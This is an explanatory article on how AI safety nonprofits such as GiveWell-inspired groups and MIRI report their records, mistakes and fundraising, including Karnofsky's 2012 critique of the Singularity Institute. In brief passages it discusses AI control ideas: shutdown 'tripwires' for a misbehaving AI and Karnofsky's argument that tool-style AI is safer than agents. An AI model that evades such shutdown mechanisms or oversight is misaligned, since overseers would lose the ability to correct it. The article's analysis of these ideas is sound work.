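# Annual Reviews, Fundraising Appeals and Anniversary Accounts of AI Safety Organizations

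## What these documents are and who they are written for

AI safety organizations try to lower the risk that advanced artificial intelligence will cause serious harm. Some do research, while others train or advise people, run places where researchers meet, or give money to the rest. Most are nonprofits that depend on donations. Much of what anyone can read about their past comes from four kinds of document that the organizations write themselves.

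An annual review is an organization's published account of a year or more of its work, usually with plans for the next period. An appeal is a published request for donations that argues for the organization's record and plans. A mistakes page is a public list an organization keeps of errors it says it has made. An anniversary account is an organization's history of itself, written to mark a milestone such as a tenth year, a change of name or a founder's departure. These kinds overlap, since a review with a donation link is also an appeal. Many reviews come out in December, when American donors make their last tax-deductible gifts of the year.

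Several of these habits came from GiveWell, a charity evaluator outside AI safety that has looked for the most cost-effective charities in global health since 2007. GiveWell began with a business plan in mid-2007. For years it published a review of the past year together with goals for the next one, so outsiders could compare its results with its plans. Since 2022 it has reported progress mainly through its board papers.

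### The organizations

The oldest of the groups is the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 with two donors, Brian and Sabine Atkins. It set out to build smarter-than-human AI, came to see such AI as a danger, and in 2013 became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The computer scientist Stuart Russell started the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in London, studies how advanced AI could cause suffering on a very large scale, for example through conflict between AI systems.

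Three other organizations provide training, career advice and places to meet. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) has run workshops on reasoning since 2012, partly in the hope that some participants would go on to work on AI risk. 80,000 Hours, named for the approximate number of working hours in a career, advises people on how to do good with their careers. Lightcone Infrastructure runs a conference campus in Berkeley and LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early argument about AI risk took place.

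Open Philanthropy gives grants, which the other organizations apply for. It grew out of GiveWell, separated from it in 2017 and took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, led Open Philanthropy for years.

### Who reads them and who pays

Small donors supply little of the money, although they are the obvious audience for an appeal. GiveWell told its board that a small number of large donors had always driven its fundraising, and that it would take 10,000 people giving $100 each to match one gift of $1 million. AI safety has even fewer large donors. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, pays for most of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which began in 2019, distributes money mostly from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. In its funding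 rounds, several recommenders each estimate how much good the next dollar would do at each applicant, and a computer program uses those estimates to propose how to divide the money.

Funders of this size can ask for budgets and question the staff. A person with $500 to give has only the published text, and so does a job candidate who wants to know whether the organization will exist in two years. Critics read it too. Groups in this field often post their appeals on LessWrong or on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of the movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Objections appear there directly under the appeal. Lightcone, unusually, raises money on a forum that it runs.

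Two financial terms recur in the appeals. Runway is how long an organization can operate on its reserves at its planned rate of spending. An organization with $600,000 in reserves that plans to spend $50,000 a month has a one-year runway. A matching grant is money that a large donor releases only as other donors give, usually one dollar for each dollar given. A match gives small donors a reason to give before the deadline. Whether it really doubles their gift depends on what the large donor would otherwise have done with the money, which is seldom clear from the appeal.

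The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had said that he was getting rich to give the money away, and in February of that year the exchange's charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, had started making large grants, many of them for work on AI risk. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund would probably fail to honor many of its commitments, and the exchange filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. Some organizations lost grants they had counted on, and others had to consider that the bankruptcy estate might demand back money they had already received.

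The Sentience Institute, a small research group that studies the moral standing of animals and AI systems, was among the organizations hurt by the collapse. It reported that it had saved enough reserves to operate for more than twelve months in case of such an event, and that some funders offering emergency money then gave priority to organizations with less. A group that expects funders to reason this way has a motive to describe its finances as tight, but it must also look sound enough to be worth funding. *Communicating the Impact of the Global Financial Crisis in Annual Reports*, a content analysis of the reports of ten Australian charities and other non-governmental organizations, starts from this tension between showing need and looking worthy of support.

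### GiveWell's list of errors, and its imitators

In December 2007 GiveWell's two founders, Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, promoted their new organization on blogs and forums while hiding or obscuring their identities. On the question-and-answer site Ask MetaFilter, Karnofsky asked as "geremiah" where he should donate, replied as "Holden0" with a link to GiveWell, and then marked that reply as the best as "geremiah" again. He also sent ten emails to bloggers under a colleague's name. GiveWell later published a complete list of these posts and messages, including one comment Hassenfeld left as "Talia".

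In an apology that GiveWell (2007) posted on 31 December, Karnofsky asked readers to keep believing in him "as someone who will admit to his lapses and mistakes". The board demoted Karnofsky to program officer and announced a financial penalty for Hassenfeld in a statement that GiveWell (2008) posted on 6 January. GiveWell explained in a set of questions and answers that each man ultimately lost $5,000 and that donors could request refunds.

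By about 2009 GiveWell's website had a section called "Our Shortcomings". The order of events suggests that the scandal prompted it. *Giving is believing*, a post on the development economics blog Aid Thoughts, praised the openness but suspected GiveWell of "airing their laundry for the sake of extra publicity". Opinion improved somewhat on MetaFilter, the community that GiveWell had tried to deceive. In the 2011 thread *Is Givewell still on MeFi's black list?*, one member called the mistakes section a somewhat novel approach, and another found it more self-critical than expected. A moderator added that the site still examined any link to GiveWell very closely.

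Each organization decides what belongs on its list of mistakes, and GiveWell has changed what it includes. It once logged strategic and managerial errors of all sorts. A version whose latest entries date from December 2014 lists premature hiring, a business plan that relied too heavily on marketing, and a failure to notice for seven months that the website had stopped counting visitors. In the November 2025 version, GiveWell leaves out missteps that mainly hurt its own productivity or growth, and those three entries are gone. It says it has tried especially hard to keep errors that might make donors reconsider. GiveWell has also become more critical of its conduct in the 2007 scandal. In the older version, it said in the founders' defense that they "did use our real first names" in many of the comments. In the newer one, it points out that they withheld their full names and their connection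 to GiveWell.

One entry in the current version of GiveWell's mistakes page also serves as a fundraising appeal. In late 2021 GiveWell wrote that it would raise $1 billion a year by 2025, which it now calls a massive overestimate. The forecast left donors with a lasting belief that GiveWell had more money than it could spend, and GiveWell says its remedy is to tell the public plainly that the charities it recommends need more funding. Another entry includes a plan that slipped. It concerns research that GiveWell has kept private since 2016 because nobody had time to prepare it for publication. In December 2018 GiveWell planned to make progress on this in 2020. It posted no update that year, reported partial progress in 2023, and in November 2025 still had 22 grant pages unpublished more than three months after approval.

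Other groups copied the format, often with an acknowledgment. The Sentience Institute credits GiveWell and Animal Charity Evaluators. In *Our Mistakes* (2022), Giving Green, which recommends climate charities, cites GiveWell and 80,000 Hours, which also has a mistakes page. Giving What We Can's *Our mistakes* begins with almost the same wording as the page of its former parent, the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the effective altruism movement's main conferences and forum.

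That parent page, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Mistakes we've made*, includes one of the most useful admissions in the genre, that the organization presented EA Funds, its service for pooling donations, too favorably in 2017 and 2018. Among other things, it retroactively lowered the bar for success and played down critical feedback. The organization also concedes that it promised more than once to publicly assess how its EA Grants program had performed, and never did. The entry on FTX names no mistake, and reports that a law firm found no evidence that anyone at the parent charity had known of the fraud. The Centre for Effective Altruism advises readers to look at what it has produced, "rather than just taking our word for things".

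### What research on annual reports has found

Since at least the early 1980s, scholars have studied how companies explain good and bad years. The best-known finding is that managers credit success to their own decisions and blame failure on circumstances, a pattern called self-serving attribution. James Bettman and Barton Weitz found it in American letters to shareholders in 1983. Tsang (2002), in *Self‐Serving Attributions in Corporate Annual Reports*, repeated their study on 208 reports that Singapore companies published in 1985 and 1994, and found the same pattern.

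Why managers do this is less settled. The motivational explanation is that they want to look good. The informational explanation is that they sincerely expect their plans to work, so they credit the plan for success and look for an outside cause of failure. Bettman and Weitz's data did not distinguish between the two explanations, while Tsang's strongly supported the informational one. A slanted account of an organization's own history is therefore not necessarily dishonest.

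Accepting blame can be strategic as well. Salancik and Meindl compared how chief executives of stable and unstable firms explained results in stockholder reports over 18 years. Managers of the unstable firms more often claimed responsibility for both good and bad results, and seemed reluctant to blame events beyond their control. The researchers concluded that these managers had little real control over results and wanted to appear to have it. A young research group with an untested plan looks more like the unstable firms than the stable ones, so its admission of an error is weak evidence of candor until the reader knows what the group lost by making it.

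Investors seem to respond well when companies admit responsibility for failure. Fiona Lee and two colleagues found that companies that took responsibility for poor performance in their annual reports had higher stock prices a year later, according to the Business Journal's *Companies Benefit by Accepting Blame for Poor Performance*. That is a correlation, and better-run companies may be more willing to accept blame. Emory University (2004) reported an experiment that tests causation more directly. Subjects read about a company that blamed bad results on an earthquake. They forgave the results when the epicenter was near the company's stores, but when it was far away, the excuse left managers worse off than saying nothing would have.

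Charities also write flattering letters. In *Epistolizing accountability*, Abnett (2023) analyzed 90 letters that the leaders of 39 international charities wrote to open their annual reports between 2015 and 2018. The letters focused on countable outputs and the charity's own actions, and hardly mentioned the people the charities meant to help.

Studies conflict on whether donors reward a charity for admitting trouble. *Does voluntary disclosure matter when nonprofit organizations violate stakeholder trust?* (Willems and Faulk, 2019) reports three online experiments with 298, 214 and 2,371 American adults. Participants imagined that they had given $100 to a fictitious charity the year before, and said how much they would give this year. In the largest experiment, those who read nothing about wrongdoing offered $101.50 on average. Those who read about a serious fraud offered $58.88 with no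 mention of disclosure, $64.21 if the charity had disclosed it voluntarily, and $54.82 if a newspaper had exposed it. For a milder fraud, the averages were $74.28 with no mention of disclosure and $77.98 with voluntary disclosure. Most of the differences between the fraud groups could easily be due to chance, and Willems and Faulk concluded that voluntary disclosure has little effect, if any.

Harris, Petrovits and Yetman (2024), in *Spreading the News*, found that donations to American charities fell after the charities reported theft or misuse of their assets in their public tax filings. The drop was larger when the charity's disclosure was not fully transparent, but only where the press had covered the case. It was smaller when the charity recovered more of the money and improved its governance. Chaudhry, Dotson and Heiss (2025), in *Navigating Hostility*, had 1,016 respondents choose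 between hypothetical charities and found that financial transparency and accountability each raised a charity's chance of being chosen by about ten percentage points.

So donors like transparency in general and punish concealment when it is exposed, but voluntarily confessing to fraud does little on its own to win their support. Evidence about fraud is a poor guide to how donors respond to the usual failure in AI safety, which is a research program that did not work or a product that never appeared. A donor who would abandon a fraudulent organization might well keep supporting an honest one whose idea failed.

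### Two rival expectations

One might expect fundraising to inflate claims of progress, because an organization knows more than its donors, its results are hard to measure, and rivals for the same money are making their own claims. The Sentience Institute faced some of this pressure in 2022, when it lost a large research grant after stressing its open-mindedness to a funder that wanted commitment and concrete plans. If this expectation is right, organizations would change their standards of success after seeing the results, leave missed promises out of the next appeal, and make bigger claims as their money runs low. They would admit only small errors or things that departed staff did long ago.

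The rival expectation is that donors who value candor reward organizations for admitting errors. Effective altruists value the willingness to change one's mind, and many donors in the movement came to it through GiveWell. Evidence for this expectation would be an organization that disclosed a serious failure before any outsider raised it, while it needed money, and then saw its support hold steady or rise. The strongest evidence would be a funder naming that candor as a reason for its grant.

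The money an organization raises after admitting failures is weak evidence, by itself, of how donors responded to the admission. Funding for AI safety rose and fell with the fortunes of a few donors, so an organization that admitted failures in early 2022, when FTX was spending freely, might have raised the same amount without doing so. The surviving appeals are also a skewed sample, because a group that lost its donors after an honest review publishes no later ones. Each expectation may also fit a different reader. A large funder can find out about failures in private and may respect a frank account of them, while small donors see only the public text, which gives the organization more reason to polish it.

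Checking one of these accounts takes three steps. The first is to find a promise, meaning a dated statement of intended results that is specific enough to check later. The second is to find the outcome, where possible from a source other than the organization's own summary, such as a publication record, a tax filing or an outside evaluation. The third is to compare the later account with both. An organization may report a missed promise or leave it out. It may also reframe the plan by giving it a different purpose or significance from the one stated at the time.

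GiveWell's first year illustrates the steps. In July 2007 it told charities that it would award its grants by December. It paid three of the five grants on time and the other two in early March 2008. For years GiveWell listed those overambitious deadlines among its major mistakes. The current page omits the entry but links to the 2015 version, which includes it.

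## The Singularity Institute, 2000 to 2013: early promises and a donor's public critique

The Singularity Institute grew out of *The Plan to Singularity*, which Yudkowsky (2000) wrote at the age of twenty. The plan set out the steps, staff and money he thought it would take to create an intelligence greater than any human's, the event he called the Singularity. He planned to do this by building a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person and keep redesigning itself until it was more intelligent. His target date was 2010, though he preferred 2005.

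Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology might soon give someone weapons capable of wiping out humanity. The year 2010 was his estimate of the deadline for achieving the plan's goal before then, not a forecast of when it would be achieved. In the email announcing the plan, he added the condition that work start soon.

Yudkowsky estimated what the proposed institute could do with different amounts of money. With between $100,000 and $1 million, it could employ at least two full-time programmers, one to work on a new programming language called Flare and Yudkowsky to work on the AI. Around $10 million would pay for development teams, writers and conventions. With $100 million to $1 billion, he wrote, the institute "should definitely be able to make it to the Singularity". He called these figures guesses, even as to order of magnitude. He expected most of the money to come from foundations and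 from rich individuals in Silicon Valley. He was right about the individuals, since the institute's best-known backers were Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, and later Tallinn.

Much of the plan was out of date within months, as Yudkowsky acknowledged in a note he added after he and the Atkinses founded the institute in July 2000. He had thought that building an AI would take an open-source industry, but he now expected a private research team to do it with fewer resources. The goal stayed the same, and until 2006 the institute's tax forms gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an online chronology. "Friendly" meant having goals that are good for humanity.

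The institute told donors the same thing when it began taking tax-deductible gifts in April 2001. In its announcement, which the Foresight Institute published as *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, it said its long-term purpose was to design, develop and teach the seed AI that would become the first to surpass humans. It estimated that year that its AI would do so "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010", but called this only a guess that depended heavily on funding. Two decades later, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel quoted the estimate in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* as one of several examples of Yudkowsky's overconfidence.

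The institute's promise about Flare, a programming language project it launched in July 2001, is easier to check than a fifteen-year range that also depends on donations. The project's documentation promised a language that could solve problems no other language realistically could. The institute canceled it in 2003.

### From programming to conferences

In April 2004, the blog post *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004) copied a passage in which the institute still described itself as "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". A year earlier, Yudkowsky had told followers that the institute was looking for an executive director and bright programmers, and that he planned to write a book on rationality to attract talent. Tyler Emerson joined as executive director in March 2004, and the institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005. That December it opened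 an appeal in which Thiel matched donations up to $100,000. Less than three months after the appeal closed, the institute held the first Singularity Summit, a one-day conference at Stanford University.

About 600 people came to the second summit, in September 2007. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, reported that the institute's chief goal was to ensure that any smarter-than-human AI that eventually emerged would be friendly to humans. An organization can work toward that goal by persuading and recruiting other people, without building the AI itself, so high attendance counts as progress in a way that it would not have in 2001.

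The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* shows that the official mission changed more slowly. In 2007 the institute was still "developing" a safe, self-modifying AI. From 2010 its mission was to develop the theory of such an AI, to foster a research community, and to "otherwise improve the probability of humanity surviving future technological advances". Almost any useful activity fits that last clause. By then the institute had run an interview series and programs for summer interns and visiting fellows, and had built a website for modeling the effects of future technology. It had also supported OpenCog, an open-source AI project under Ben Goertzel, the institute's director of research. In 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong and completed the Sequences, a long series of blog posts about reasoning. Many of the visiting fellows had first heard of the institute through LessWrong.

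Tallinn and another donor, Edwin Evans, matched gifts of up to $125,000 in the winter of 2010–11. In correspondence that GiveWell (2011) published a few months later, Tallinn praised the summit as a place to spread ideas about AI risk, and quoted an AI developer at Google who had urged colleagues to listen to Yudkowsky. He wanted more from the institute on research, and suggested "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it began to misbehave.

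The Singularity Institute went further in its 2011 strategic plan, claiming that its research and academic outreach had "set the agenda" for making advanced AI beneficial. To show how influential the wider movement was, it quoted a newspaper essay criticizing such ideas, in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier wrote of their "tremendous currency" in Silicon Valley.

### Karnofsky's objections to the ideas

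In June 2010 Karnofsky wrote on the GiveWell blog that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. He interviewed its staff in February 2011 and published the transcript. On 11 May 2012 he posted a much longer critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, on LessWrong, where he thought everyone interested would see it. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the institute, and he advised them to withhold their money.

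Karnofsky began by supposing that the institute had succeeded in building an AI far more capable than people, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument that its goals were safe. He still put the chance of catastrophe at more than 90 percent. He quoted a LessWrong user, Wei Dai, on cryptography, where experts still find mistakes in security proofs after decades of practice. The proof might rest on the wrong definition of safety, or the AI might have a faulty picture of the world. The institute itself taught that small errors could be fatal, and Karnofsky saw nothing in its approach that would let anyone test the theory before relying on it.

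Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action itself. Programmers can usually separate the calculating from the acting, so he saw no reason why a very powerful AI could not stop after calculating and explain its results. Such a tool could help researchers work out how to make an agent safe. He argued that by assuming advanced AI would be an agent, the institute was promoting the more dangerous option.

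Some people had told Karnofsky that competitors would build agents anyway in a race for power. He answered that anyone so reckless would also ignore the institute's safety theory. This answer deals with reckless programmers, but it is less convincing about careful ones who find a tool reliable and gradually let it do more on its own.

Karnofsky's third objection was that the theory would probably never matter. Specialized AI might transform the world before any general AI arrived, making earlier safety work useless. Alternatively, making a program intelligent might turn out to be the same task as making it helpful, as it seemed to be for Siri, Apple's voice assistant. He saw a more than 90 percent chance that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up irrelevant, unimportant or nonsensical. To reconcile this estimate with the charge that the institute was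 making catastrophe more likely, Karnofsky said that its work would most likely have no effect, and that any effect it did have would be harmful.

He did not claim to have refuted the institute's arguments, which he considered too vague for that, and he did not dismiss its cause. Supporters often told him that even a tiny chance of preventing human extinction justified a donation. He rejected that reasoning and pointed out that Yudkowsky did too. He suggested that donors who cared about extinction could put their money in a fund reserved for preventing it and wait for better organizations, so the institute was not entitled to their support just because it was the only group working on the problem.

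### His objections to the record and management

The rest of Karnofsky's critique did not depend on a view about AI. He thought that an organization making such enormous claims should have won more impressive endorsements. Supporters had pointed him to Thiel and to the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, but after watching both speak at the summits, he concluded that they disagreed with the institute. Thiel wanted faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil expected safety to come from transparency and strong institutions. Karnofsky suspected that they might be supporting the institute because of the summit. If he was right, the money the summit attracted was weak evidence that anyone accepted the institute's theory.

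Karnofsky had also seen no statement that the institute had fallen short, and no explanation of what it would do differently. The strategic plan and a new series of monthly updates were improvements, but their goals were basic, such as designing a new website, or vague, such as publishing more papers. In 2001 the institute had named the years in which it might build a superhuman AI, but by 2012, in Karnofsky's reading, it had almost stopped making promises that anyone could check.

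Karnofsky also complained that staff and supporters seemed to think they reasoned better than other people, and the institute was spinning off a group, the future CFAR, to teach the skill. He had read and enjoyed most of the Sequences, but compared them to essays on the qualities of a good basketball player, which do not show that the author can play. As evidence of better reasoning, he wanted to see successful businesses, prestigious awards or clear innovations. The practical danger was that people who believe they are unusually rational can blame every rejection on the other side's poor reasoning, and so never improve their arguments.

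He found that most of the staff's time seemed to go to things other than AI or the theory of making it safe, such as LessWrong posts, rationality training and Yudkowsky's popular books. Yudkowsky's own plan from 2000 supports the complaint, because under that plan the institute's 2009 budget of $541,080 was enough for at least two people to write software full-time.

The last item was a 2009 theft in which a former contractor took $118,803, about 22 percent of the institute's budget that year. An intern, Amy Willey Labenz, discovered it in November. Karnofsky regarded the loss as a major failure of hiring or internal controls, and complained that the institute had never published a satisfactory account of it.

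He said that he could change his mind, and promised to read up to 50,000 words of replies authorized by the institute. He added that new achievements or endorsements might also persuade him. He had a generally good impression of the new leadership but little basis yet for judging it.

### Replies about AI

Luke Muehlhauser had joined the institute as an intern in April 2011 and become its executive director that November. He read a draft of Karnofsky's critique and let him publish his reaction. Muehlhauser wrote that the complaints were either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or wrong but ones the institute had not yet answered clearly in writing. Karnofsky counted this response in the institute's favor.

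Yudkowsky first answered the argument about tools in the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He granted that tools and agents might differ somewhat in safety, but he thought the hard part was getting the mathematics right, which was not much easier for a tool. Another reader observed that people might follow a tool's complicated plan without understanding it, and so do what an agent would have done. A systems administrator described how he routinely wrote programs that answered questions, then let the reliable ones act with as little human input as possible. He had learned to do this safely through many errors, and the programs still surprised him. His example answers Karnofsky better than the argument about a race for power does, because it doesn't assume that anyone is reckless.

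In a separate reply, Muehlhauser explained why he still considered the institute important to donate to. He addressed much of his argument to people who already cared about extinction. He wrote that preventing a biotechnology disaster would give humanity only a few years or decades before the next danger, whereas a Friendly AI could secure the future for good. He answered the objection that the theory would become irrelevant by saying that a team of specialists would also learn which kinds of research were likely to stay useful. When a commenter asked why governments could not ban dangerous AI research, he said that nuclear weapons require rare materials that can be tracked, while AI research requires "a few computers".

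The institute authorized three replies, two by Muehlhauser and one by Yudkowsky. They totaled 13,940 words, little more than a quarter of what Karnofsky had offered to read. Several readers found them thin. In the comments under *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, one quoted a summary from an online chat: "yes we are bad but we will improve". Karnofsky responded that the broader the institute's mission, the more impressive its team needed to be. He said a group with a narrow mission, such as analyzing how to specify safe goals, could more easily show that it was right for the job.

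### What the institute conceded

Muehlhauser, who had taken over the institute, wrote in a comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that when he telephoned its advisors, most told him nobody from the institute had ever asked for their advice. He had approached almost every problem by reading what experts recommended, consulting people who had solved it before, and doing as they said. He listed improvements that he and his colleagues had made, including a donor database and a strategic plan. Labenz had consolidated the bank accounts, and three or four people now checked them regularly.

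Yudkowsky remarked that these improvements could not have happened without more money than the institute had raised in earlier years. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, replying that many of the changes cost very little and that the institute had found money for Goertzel's research and for apartments for visiting fellows. Yudkowsky then said he had meant something else. He had known that he lacked the ability to run the organization, and the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either. Donations had kept it going until it could hire Muehlhauser.

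Yudkowsky was a founder and still on the staff when he admitted a sizable failing of his own. If fundraising appeals only exaggerated, one would expect them to admit only small errors or errors by people who had left. The admission hurt him less than it might have, because he had never claimed to be a good manager and his standing rested on his research and writing. It also helped the institute's case for funding, since past donors had not wasted their money if it had kept a badly run charity going until it found a good director. One reader asked for a plainer version, in which Yudkowsky would thank donors for funding the institute until it "stumbled across" competent employees.

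A dispute in the same thread shows how a group can start to reinterpret its past within a few years. One commenter wrote that the visiting fellows program was largely meant to develop people for useful roles, including replacing the existing management. Another, who knew how the institute had scored the fellows, thought this purpose had been invented later. Fellows earned points for writing conference papers and for their standing on LessWrong, but none for improving the organization. When he offered to help run the institute, someone told him he was "too competent" and should start another business.

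The theft is the most direct evidence on whether candor helps a charity with its donors. In a comment under *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, someone who had been in the board meeting explained that the directors expected donors to punish them for reporting it. They reported it anyway because they did not want secrets that others could expose, felt they owed donors honesty, and knew that embezzlers tend to move from charity to charity until one prosecutes. Muehlhauser knew of another charity that had told nobody about a larger theft. These accounts are the institute's own, but they fit the experiments in which voluntary disclosure of fraud did little to win donors over. They do not answer Karnofsky's complaint, which was about how little the institute had explained after it disclosed the loss.

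When asked why no outside accountant audited the institute's books, Muehlhauser said it was hiring a bookkeeper to get them ready for an audit. He then made a small appeal for money to fix the weak financial controls, saying "Anyway, this all requires donations" and promising to honor any gift earmarked for the purpose.

Under his own reply to a critic, Muehlhauser, the charity's director, also wondered whether explaining so much was wise. Detailed communication might show donors why the work mattered, or it might mainly give them more statements to disagree with and erode the goodwill that had made them give. He worried that the second possibility was closer to the truth.

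### A new name and a narrower purpose

Some of the reforms had begun before the critique appeared. The institute announced the establishment of CFAR on 8 May 2012, three days earlier, and its strategic plan dated from the previous year. Karnofsky may still have influenced them, since Muehlhauser had read his draft and Karnofsky had raised the lack of endorsements and measurable goals in the February 2011 interview.

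The larger changes followed within nine months, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In August 2012 the institute started a monthly newsletter. In November it held a week-long workshop on logic, probability and reflection, the first in a series on the mathematics of safe AI. In December Singularity University, a separate organization, announced it was acquiring the Singularity Summit. On 30 January 2013 the institute changed its name to MIRI, and the next month it published Muehlhauser's introductory book on AI risk.

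Karnofsky had complained that the institute's activities did not match its goals. The institute addressed this mostly by handing activities to others, with CFAR taking over the rationality training and Singularity University taking over the summit. Some supporters were glad to see MIRI concentrate on research, while others feared that the summit would lose its emphasis on the long term. The new name dropped the word "Singularity", but the 2013 mission statement kept part of the founding plan. Its last item, after research, public awareness and advice, was to build a smarter-than-human intelligence with "humane, stable goals", though now only "as necessary".

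On his personal website, Yudkowsky tells readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Garfinkel objects in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* that when Yudkowsky writes about his early mistakes, he mainly explains why he was slow to see that a superhuman AI might be dangerous. Garfinkel found no comparable discussion of the missed dates. His essay is a deliberately one-sided selection, and Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he has openly acknowledged being wrong and that few people would want to answer for what they wrote at twenty. But donors were giving money based on the early plans from 2001, and they could not learn what became of the project from an author's change of mind. MIRI later covered these years in a single sentence.

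Karnofsky kept questioning MIRI, and in Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), recorded that October, he asked who was working on what. Muehlhauser and two colleagues were handling administration, organizing workshops and trying small experiments in outreach and grant writing. Paul Christiano, a young researcher, was developing a result from the November 2012 workshop. Yudkowsky was next going to write up the open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps with a first draft on Facebook. Open Philanthropy first gave MIRI a grant in 2016, after an assessment of its research.

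## MIRI, 2014 to 2026: research promises, an admission of failure and a new mission

MIRI spent about $950,000 in 2014, the year it published its first research agenda. The agenda described mathematical problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Muehlhauser left in 2015, and Nate Soares took over as executive director. MIRI then had three researchers, with two more about to start.

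That summer Soares (2015) set five fundraising targets and invited donors to "collectively decide" how fast MIRI should grow. With $250,000, MIRI could keep a year's reserves and hire one to three more researchers. With $500,000, it could expand to ten core researchers over the year. Raising $1.5 million would pay for someone to recruit top mathematicians from around the world, and $3 million would pay for specialized conferences and programming tournaments. At $6 million, MIRI would start a second research team to try a different approach to alignment. Soares expected a donation in 2015 to accomplish much more than one made several years later.

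MIRI raised $631,957 from 263 donors, its largest total up to then and enough to reach the second target. A year later it employed seven researchers, one of them an assistant, and had another seven people on contract. Strictly speaking, Soares had promised only that MIRI would be able to afford ten researchers. MIRI listed the new hires in its 2016 appeal without mentioning that number, but said in a footnote that it had hired fewer researchers than planned.

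The 2016 appeal had a basic target of $750,000 and raised $589,248 from 251 donors. In its November newsletter, MIRI said it needed to raise the remaining $160,000 over the next month to go ahead with its plans for 2017. Donors had made up the difference by 22 December.

That appeal also contained the most specific research goal in any of these documents. Soares wanted MIRI to produce a "fully naturalized" version of AIXI by 2020, a benchmark he called very ambitious. AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power that exists outside the world it acts on. A fully naturalized version would describe an agent inside its world. MIRI did not mention the benchmark when it reviewed its research in December 2020.

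One reader told MIRI in the comments that the evidence of good research was too thin to justify spending $2 million a year. The critic had looked for industry involvement, academic endorsements and collaborations, and had found little of each, though the new conference papers seemed promising. Rob Bensinger, who had helped draft the appeal, had already said that a nonprofit could do useful work that academics had no incentive to do, and that MIRI would lose this advantage if it judged itself by publications. MIRI's responses to Open Philanthropy's review of its research also troubled the critic, because they seemed to imply that even experts could not appreciate the work without long conversations with MIRI. The critic lost a $1,000 bet that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would be no more favorable than its last.

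### The best year for donations

In 2017 MIRI decided to test new ideas by writing software, alongside its mathematical work. MIRI (2017) said it wanted about ten more researchers within two years, most of them software engineers. It expected to spend $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019, up from $1.9 million. Its first fundraising target, $625,000, would pay for this growth in 2018 but not in 2019. The second, $850,000, would cover both years, and the third, $1.25 million, would let MIRI hire about twice as quickly.

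The appeal was fairly restrained. MIRI warned that most experiments fail and said it did not want donors to expect immediate success. It suggested that long-time supporters might consider giving to other projects that year, since its reserves were unusually solid. Still, it said it knew of nowhere that an extra dollar would do more good.

According to MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018), the drive raised $2,504,625, twice its highest target, from 358 donors. The total included a $300,000 match from three professional poker players and $763,970 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. About two thirds of the money arrived in cryptocurrency, whose prices had soared that year, so it is hard to credit the appeal's restraint for the result. In *2017 in Review* (2018), MIRI called 2017 its best fundraising year to date and thanked the cryptocurrency community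 and Open Philanthropy for the increase.

### Research that donors could not see

In its 2017 appeal, MIRI said it aimed to share new insights with leading groups of AI developers. Eleven months after the drive closed, it announced that most of its results would stay private. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) called the policy "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep a result private unless it decided to release it, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety.

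In its secret research, MIRI looked for a different way to build AI. Most modern systems learn by gradient descent, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers in small steps to reduce the system's errors. People can see that the finished system works without understanding how. MIRI hoped to find methods that were as broadly useful but whose workings people could understand from the start. Soares called the general aim "deconfusion", by which he meant becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. His example was infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but no longer confuses a well-taught student.

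Soares gave several reasons for secrecy. A better theory of AI might help people build more powerful systems as well as safer ones. He gave the example of probability theory, which cannot itself recognize a cat in a photograph but was central to the discovery of methods that can. Researchers who worried about this had been shying away from ideas before fully forming them, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone agreed to share nothing. Writing for outsiders also took time. Soares compared MIRI's research to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned their contents into a few equations.

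Soares acknowledged that the policy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit people and get criticism from other scientists. It would also make fundraising harder, because donors would be less able to tell whether the work deserved their support. He said these drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier, and that it now seemed workable partly because money was less scarce. Generous donations in 2017 therefore helped MIRI adopt the policy.

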